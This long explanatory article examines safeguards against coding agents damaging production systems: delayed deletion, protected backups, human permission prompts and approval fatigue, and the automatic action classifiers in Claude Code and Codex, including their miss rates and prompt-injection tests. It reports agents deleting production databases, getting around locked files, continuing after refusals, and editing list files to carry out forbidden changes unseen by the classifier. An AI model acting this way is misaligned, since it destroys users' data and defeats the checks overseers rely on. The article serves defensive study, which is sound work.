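These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, and Prisma 8 still lacks some features of the previous version. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the production credentials from connecting to the database directly. Prisma plans a service that applies changes for the agent, so the agent never holds those credentials.

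### Time to undo a deletion

Before April 2026, Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to cancel, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same request. Railway has since given both the same delay, as it confirmed in a reply to sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* If Railway had made this change a few weeks earlier, Crane could have cancelled the deletion and reopened on Saturday with his data intact.

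Nobody can use or browse the volume during the delay. According to a reply in another support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the way to restore it is through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. Somebody has to notice that email before the 48 hours end. If the volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the deadline is Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

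The delay covers the deletion of a whole volume, but an agent can also empty a database and leave the volume in place, as happened in July 2026. Recovering from that requires a record of the database's earlier contents. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore a production database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on its Core plan. The user must choose a moment before the mistake, and any valid changes made after that moment must be entered again.

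Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, which prevents AWS from deleting the database until someone turns the setting off. This stops accidents such as his, but it may do less against an agent that keeps trying, because an account with enough rights can turn the setting off first. In Lim and Neo's tests, agents usually got around a locked file when it blocked their task.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

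PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but lost access to them along with their databases. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Grigorev now exports the data every night to separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage and that keeps earlier versions of each file. These copies would survive another mistaken Terraform command, but they are still at AWS, and an agent with full control of the account that holds them could delete them too. Keeping them in a second account to which the agent has no credentials would prevent that, but would add another account to manage.

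A backup also has to be restorable. Grigorev had never fully tested restoring his, so he set up a nightly routine that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes, and he then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. The query confirms that the database opens, but it doesn't check that every record is there.

How much a company loses depends on how often it makes backups. Grigorev's nightly backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so a backup from that morning would have been missing up to 21 hours of students' work. Some students might have had to resubmit their homework. The booking company would have taken payments and promised rooms in those hours, so it would need more frequent backups, which cost more to store.

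Extra copies of data also create a risk. Grigorev can now load real student data on his own computer for experiments, but an agent working there could read or leak it. Restoring a backup doesn't undo data theft, so a company has to rely on limiting what data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

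## What a person at the keyboard catches and misses

Narrow credentials and good backups limit what a wrong command can destroy. A person at the keyboard may be able to stop the command before it runs, but won't always do so. Lemkin and Grigorev were both working with their agents when the agents deleted their data, and Grigorev had seen the plan and let it go ahead.

### Being present, watching and answering

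When a company says a person supervises its agent, it may mean that someone is present while the agent works, watches its output and interrupts it, or answers its permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before it runs.

Having an engineer present does not by itself prevent a failure, but it can speed up recovery. An engineer at work may notice the failing site in time to cancel a delayed deletion, but at night hotel guests may notice it first.

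A person who watches can also stop an agent that is going the wrong way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 percent said they watch the output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening, reported by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, while 34 percent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

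As developers gain experience, they rely more on watching the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that share passes 40 percent, and the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

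That strategy suits mistakes that take time to develop, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program. It does little against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people who supervised web-browsing agents on pages with manipulative designs. Supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the participants concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight of them said they switched between reading the agent's plan and watching its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

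A permission prompt means the person doesn't have to rush to stop an action, because the harness waits for an answer. The prompt only helps if it appears for the right action and the person understands the request and knows enough to judge it.

### What a person knows that the agent does not

The engineer at the booking company may remember that this shell has been connected to production since the morning. She may know that a colleague still needs one of the old branches, or that last night's backup failed. If nobody wrote these facts down, neither the agent nor an automatic check can find them in the text.

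The person at the keyboard also knows what she meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's earlier words as covering the action. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not mentioned overwriting the project's history, but could have said immediately whether the request included it.

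In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. One interviewee, who recalled an agent asking to delete the computer's C drive, asks the agent for a reason before any deletion and prefers to delete things personally.

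But a person can be wrong too, as Grigorev was about his state file and Lemkin's team was about its database. Either would probably have approved the agent's command if the confirmation prompt had only repeated it.

### Requests that are hard to judge

Even a person with the right knowledge needs to see what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a decision. Because the collection covers only reported cases, it shows how approval prompts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

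The main problem is that prompts show the command but not its effect. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt displayed a long chain of shell instructions with error handling and a search at the end. A short command can be just as opaque. A request to build a project looks routine even to someone who reads every character of the prompt, but building may run a script from a software package that somebody has tampered with, and the script could copy the user's login keys.

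*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line, which it ranks among the least informative forms. Tools use richer forms, such as a view of the changed lines in a file or a plan in ordinary language, mainly for file edits and whole plans. Shell commands therefore usually come with the poorest explanation, even though they can do the most damage.

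When the agent writes its request, it has already read whatever misled it. If a false log entry has led the booking company's agent to try to downgrade the database, the agent will present the downgrade as a repair, and the engineer will read the attacker's argument in the agent's words. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its classifier because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a wrong decision. A person at the keyboard sees those messages and may depend on them to understand the command.

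An honest mistake causes the same problem. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane for approval, it would presumably have said it was deleting a staging volume, because that was its guess. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, notes that flawed results often look complete and plausible.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Another worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing the same kind of request repeatedly.

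Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.

Anthropic contrasts this with the plans an agent presents before it starts work, 39 percent of which users reject. Plans are in ordinary language and come up far less often than commands. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so they would not necessarily catch 39 percent of dangerous plans. But the figure does show that the same users read some requests and push back. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin their oversight while configuring the agent and planning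 the work, well before the first command.

Many users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Fatigue also appears when reviewers have more to look at than a single command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. The average approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in a reviewer's early reviews to 36.8 percent in their late ones, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but it remained after the researchers controlled for the date. The submissions had also not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over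 the same period. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit under a growing workload fits the pattern better than well-founded trust alone.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its commands carefully. Of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who had not). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

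In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people had finished too fast. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can also be sensible. Still, a sizeable group admitted to approving even destructive or privileged commands this way, and people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness.

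### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic measured whether people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment the vendor had set up and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested its action classifier on the same commands.

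The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that only the classifier blocked 800 of the commands and only the tester blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
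| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands (89.0 percent), and the tester alone would have stopped 13.6 percent. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6 percent), so the tester added 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's share.

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate, they would have blocked about 16. Commands that a classifier misses seem to look harmless to people too, so a second reviewer who sees the same text will probably catch fewer of them than the reviewer's overall rate suggests.

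Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more earlier prompts they blocked about 5 percent. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may not be the only cause. Testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who had never read the prompts closely.

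Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer whose own customers' data is in the database would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was unrelated to the work around it, which should have made it easier to notice than a real mistake. It is also unclear how well the testers knew the shell, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text, while the chart that Willison (2026) describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* labels them developers.

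More important for production work, the experiment put people in an unfamiliar test environment, where they couldn't draw on knowledge such as which database is live. Every command was also visibly dangerous, whereas a command meant for staging but sent to production may look harmless. The 6 commands that only people caught are therefore a poor estimate of what an engineer adds on a familiar system. The 910 approvals are better evidence, because people who don't read a prompt can't apply what they know to it.

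Another experiment suggests that the artificial setting does not fully explain how little Anthropic's testers caught. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who do not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. Like Anthropic's testers, they had nothing at stake, but they caught a far larger share.

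The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, with the recipient, the data or the amount. That may have helped, but the comparison with Anthropic's test can't prove it, because Yan's sessions were also short and more than a third of the requests were bad, while Anthropic's testers faced one planted command in a whole session. Even in these favourable conditions, people let 40 percent of the unwanted actions through, and 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

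### A comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

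Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real projects, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so people who used it had chosen it, and they may have done different work or written clearer requests. Some users may have kept manual approval because they were working on production, where a mistake is more likely to reach level 7.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a block by the classifier makes a flag more likely. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would then be harmful, and the ranking would reverse. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

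Some of the harm under "manual approval" may also have come from commands that no one was asked to approve, since about half of users had rules that let some commands through. The comparison is fair evidence about manual approval as people actually set it up, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who reads each request.

### What a useful confirmation prompt needs

If the booking company's agent tries to empty the table of reservations, a typical approval prompt will show the engineer one line of code. A more useful prompt might read: "Production, bookings database. Delete all 61,340 reservations. Last backup at 02:00 today. Later reservations cannot be restored." She can judge that in a few seconds, if she still reads the prompts.

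That requires prompts to be rare, which research on computer warnings supports. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues on how people get used to repeated warnings, which happens more slowly when the warnings change their appearance. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment also suggests that prompts need to be rare.

Seeing fewer prompts does not by itself make people more careful, however. Yan had a second group answer only 10 requests picked out by a model, including all 7 unwanted actions. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 requests. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average. It approved 66.8 percent of the prompts it saw about unwanted actions, compared with 40.3 percent for the people who answered every request. Eighteen requests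 may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts probably help people stay attentive over a long day rather than making them more attentive to begin with.

It also matters how a company makes prompts rare. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions but quietly widens what the agent may do. Salerno and colleagues warn against learning a user's preferences from past approvals, since these may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. A company could instead ask a person only about actions that a classifier has blocked. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, so engineers there would see few such prompts. But Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If people answered these rarer prompts the same way, they would undo 85 percent of the classifier's correct blocks.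 The prompt would at least have to state that the classifier had blocked the action, and why.

When a request names the environment and the target, the engineer can compare them with what she knows. Earlier research on phone permissions and security warnings, which Yan and Salerno and colleagues review, found that people often overlook or misunderstand technical requests, and that a warning has to match how its reader thinks about the risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8 percent said they check which file a request names, so many people would probably check a database name too. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes in code are less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. They suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check.

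None of these studies tested a prompt that names the environment. Such a prompt would help only if the harness took the name from the actual connection. If the agent supplied the name and had mistaken production for staging, it would write "staging", and the prompt would repeat the error.

An approval prompt that shows the number of affected objects should help reveal a command that goes too far. An engineer who asked for the removal of three old branches will notice a request to delete forty. Little research supports this so far. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future studies, that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions. A count can also mislead. At PocketOS it would have been one, because the command deleted a single volume. For a container such as a volume, the prompt needs to state what is inside.

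A harness can't always work out a command's effects in advance. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent run its commands but holds back the changes until the user has reviewed them. The user can then review the results once instead of guessing what many separate commands will do. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. YoloFS can hold back changes to files on the user's computer, but not a request that has already reached a hosting provider.

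The prompt should warn more strongly when an action is harder to undo. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable, while 31 percent were easy to repair. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how an action can be rolled back, and that irreversible actions require an extra confirmation. They did not test such a prompt, but their participants already consider whether an action can be undone, and warnings should match how the reader sees the risk. The prompt must also be right about whether the action can be undone, and an agent may get this wrong, as Replit's did.

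A refusal also needs a clear meaning. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach. An engineer could then forbid any change to the reservations table, however the agent tried to make it.

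### Reviewing production changes personally

Anthropic found that its classifier answers prompts better than people do, but still recommends that users review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's documentation also warns against treating auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

The advice can still make sense despite the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, because they were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts about somebody else's project. An engineer examining one database change on her own system has the time and knowledge they lacked. None of these studies measured how many dangerous changes such a review catches. The argument for it is that she has knowledge nobody else has, and that a few minutes' reading takes little effort compared with the harm of losing a production database. Developers seem to want this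 arrangement, since 65 percent in Wu and colleagues' survey asked for a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

If a company writes an "ask" rule for a command, Claude Code prompts a person before running it, even when auto mode handles the other commands. The rule matches the command as the agent writes it, so an agent that gets the same result with a different command may not trigger the prompt. A firmer arrangement is for the agent to prepare the change and the engineer to run it from an account the agent can't use.

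Either arrangement is harder to keep to under a deadline. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding not to read anything the agent produced. During an outage, the booking company's engineer would be under even more pressure, and the agent would be more likely to propose a drastic repair. She will have more time to read if the company has decided beforehand which repairs an agent may make without her.

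## Automatic checks on what the agent reads and does

Once a company has decided which repairs an agent may make, the harness can enforce that decision on every command. The simplest check is a list of permitted commands, which is predictable but is based only on a command's wording. Newer checks use a second language model to judge what a command would do and whether the user asked for it. They can handle commands that nobody listed in advance, but they also make mistakes.

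### Lists of allowed commands

An allow rule names a command, or its first few words, that the agent may run without approval. A deny rule identifies a command the same way and blocks it. The booking company might allow the single command that runs its website's tests. Such a rule applies the same way every time, whatever the agent has read in a log.

A rule that lets the agent run a general interpreter, such as Python, allows almost anything. The rule checks only that the command begins with "python", but an interpreter carries out whatever instructions it receives, including instructions to delete files, contact other computers or start other programs. An engineer who adds the rule so that the agent stops asking for permission to run one small script has also approved every Python script the agent writes later, including one that empties a database.

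Many people have such rules. In Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 5 percent had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43 percent had one allowing an interpreter. It is unclear whether these are shares of all command-line users or only of the half who had written a rule, but even in the second case, nearly a quarter of all users had a rule that allowed almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run every command starting with "python".

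Claude Code ignores permission rules for interpreters while auto mode is on and restores them afterwards, though Anthropic admits that its list of risky rules can't be complete. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI recommends rules that name a precise command, such as a project's test command.

Even a precise rule approves a command by name, regardless of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a task in which the agent ran exactly the database command its user had requested, and the command also deleted three tables. An allow rule for that command would not have prevented the deletion, and Claude Code's auto mode also allowed the command to run.

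### How auto mode checks text and actions

Auto mode begins with an input probe, which scans tool results such as files, web pages and shell output before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the context. The agent still receives the text, so it may follow the instructions anyway. Because the probe looks for instructions, it may also miss a false log entry that contains only a wrong explanation of a fault. The detectors in Pasquini and colleagues' study mostly missed such entries.

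The action classifier then checks each command the agent proposes, unless a rule or a built-in exemption has already settled it. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the command runs immediately. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the doubtful ones need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

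The classifier checks an action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The default block list in Anthropic's documentation includes production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it and names what makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants the agent to overwrite a branch's history must name the branch.

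Users can also set limits in conversation. If the engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until she lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction is lost if the harness replaces that part with a summary. A deny rule avoids this problem. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, similarly distinguishes an instruction in a project file, which is only a preference, from a permission rule, which is a control.

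Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's own messages from the classifier. Suppose a log entry at the booking company leads the agent to try to upload a file of passwords to a stranger's server. The classifier is given the engineer's question about a slow search page and the proposed upload, but not the log entry. Sending passwords to an unknown address doesn't fit the question, which is good reason to block the upload. A proposal to install an older version of the database is harder to judge, because it could be a sensible response to the engineer's request. The rule against production changes might still block it, unless she had asked the agent to apply the repair.

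*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every test action when the user's message contained the instruction to take it. That makes sense if the user wrote the instruction, but if the engineer pastes a customer's error report into her request, the classifier may treat the customer's words as her permission.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that the session would end at this point if no user was there to respond. According to the current documentation, the agent instead keeps working and only the blocked action doesn't run.

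Anthropic gives an example from its own computing cluster. During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 pods, the units that run the cluster's programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent can edit files and run commands inside the sandbox without review, but must request permission to go outside it, for example to use the network. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after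 the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can occasionally look something up itself. This lets it find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but it also means the reviewer reads whatever an attacker has written in a log.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure falls to 90.2 percent when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny, but a production team would worry most about deletions.

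OpenAI warns that the reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox. If the booking company gave the sandbox a working connection to the production database, the agent could change the data without review. To prevent endless attempts, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

### Error rates and a worked example

A check can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. The share of dangerous actions it lets through is its false negative rate. Anthropic published these results for auto mode in March 2026:

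| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked.

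Suppose the booking company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The real share will depend on the company and its work. Auto mode would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions (0.4 percent) and miss about 3 of the 20 dangerous ones (17 percent). The first stage alone would miss only about one dangerous action but would block about 850 harmless ones, which would make the agents very tiresome to use.

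About 70 percent of the 57 blocks would therefore be false alarms, even though the check rarely blocks a harmless action. After seeing so many false alarms, an engineer who reviews the blocks may start approving the blocked actions out of habit. The check would also have only about a 2 percent chance of stopping all 20 dangerous actions, if the misses are independent.

The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses among only 52 actions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, so in the example, auto mode could be expected to miss two to six of the 20 dangerous actions.

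That range covers only uncertainty due to chance. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to adjust the first stage and compare designs, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. The classifier now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. It did better in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but that result doesn't update the 17 percent figure because the planted commands were all clearly dangerous.

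### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse on requests that were ambiguous by design. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 128 operations tasks, which were to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services and remove stored files. Each test system contained objects the agent was allowed to change and similar ones it was not, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

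The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something off limits. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a false negative rate of 81.0 percent. In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The test system kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and an agent that couldn't find the proper command often edited the list directly. The classifier reviewed the other 91 forbidden changes and allowed 64, or 70.3 percent. It also blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted changes it reviewed.

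The gap for file edits could also matter on a real system. If the booking company's servers automatically apply any change to a routing file, editing that file changes production, even though the edit looks like ordinary coding.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81 percent directly with Anthropic's 17 percent, which came from ordinary work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found another reason for the high rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The checks missed 54 percent of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93 percent in Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent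 to remove old files from a range of tickets and didn't mention that other people's files were off limits.

A check can't apply a rule that isn't in its input, although it could withhold a verdict. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which environment, owner and part of the software the agent was allowed to touch. They then reran the checks on the same recorded actions, with and without the sentence.

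| Product | Forbidden actions missed: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests is 67 percent here and 54 percent in the live run because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three runs.

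The added sentence also helped the agents, which proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the full tasks with the limits stated. This is a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key. An engineer writing in a hurry would probably leave something out, and the study did not test incomplete limits.

The agent could also ask about limits that the request leaves out, as Yang and colleagues recommend when the scope is unclear. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A company that uses auto mode for operations work therefore has more reason to state the limits at the start.

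A stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's classifier went from 10 misses in 24 to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but the stronger model had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The classifier therefore also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

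### Information that the check lacks

Keeping tool results from the classifier protects it from planted text but can hide facts the classifier needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a common checking procedure and nine models. Even with the limits stated, the checks missed 60 percent of forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4 percent with them.

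Anthropic accepted this drawback in exchange for better protection against prompt injection. A company can partly make up for it by writing a small program that attaches its own notes to a tool result for the classifier to read. The booking company could use one to show the classifier who owns a job without passing on the rest of the text.

More information helps only if the check acts on it. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. That may be a reasonable justification when the action affects a scratch file, but it doesn't give the agent the right to cancel a colleague's job.

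*Shall We Approve?* tests a check that first runs a command in a sandbox, then gives the approving model a short report of the effects. For the command that deleted three tables, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The check blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the part its user needed. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

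A trial run needs a safe copy of whatever the command will change. This is simple to make for a small database on a developer's computer, but may not be possible for a system at a hosting provider.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

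Anthropic reports that the false negative rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. That figure combines the unseen attacks with those Apollo had shared, so it partly measures how well Anthropic fixed problems it already knew about. The results on unseen attacks alone are better evidence. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. If 12 of every 100 unseen attacks got through at first, about 8 would get through the improved classifier.

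Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex as they stood in July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

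Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and 720 different scenarios would have been stronger evidence. If all the attempts were independent, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, the ten runs of each scenario use the same trick, and a trick that fails once will probably fail again. If the ten runs always ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 observations, and the upper limit would be about 4 percent.

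The real limit is probably somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the number of independent attempts that the test is worth is roughly

720 / (1 + 9ρ).

With ρ at 0.5, for example, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the limit is about 2.3 percent. ρ can't be estimated from the results because every run ended the same way. These limits apply only to attacks similar to the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current one.

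The test is also a poor measure of how much protection auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. With neither auto mode nor permission prompts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models and 720 attempts on each, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Shaikh and Montaruli similarly found that poisoned tool descriptions rarely worked on recent Claude models.

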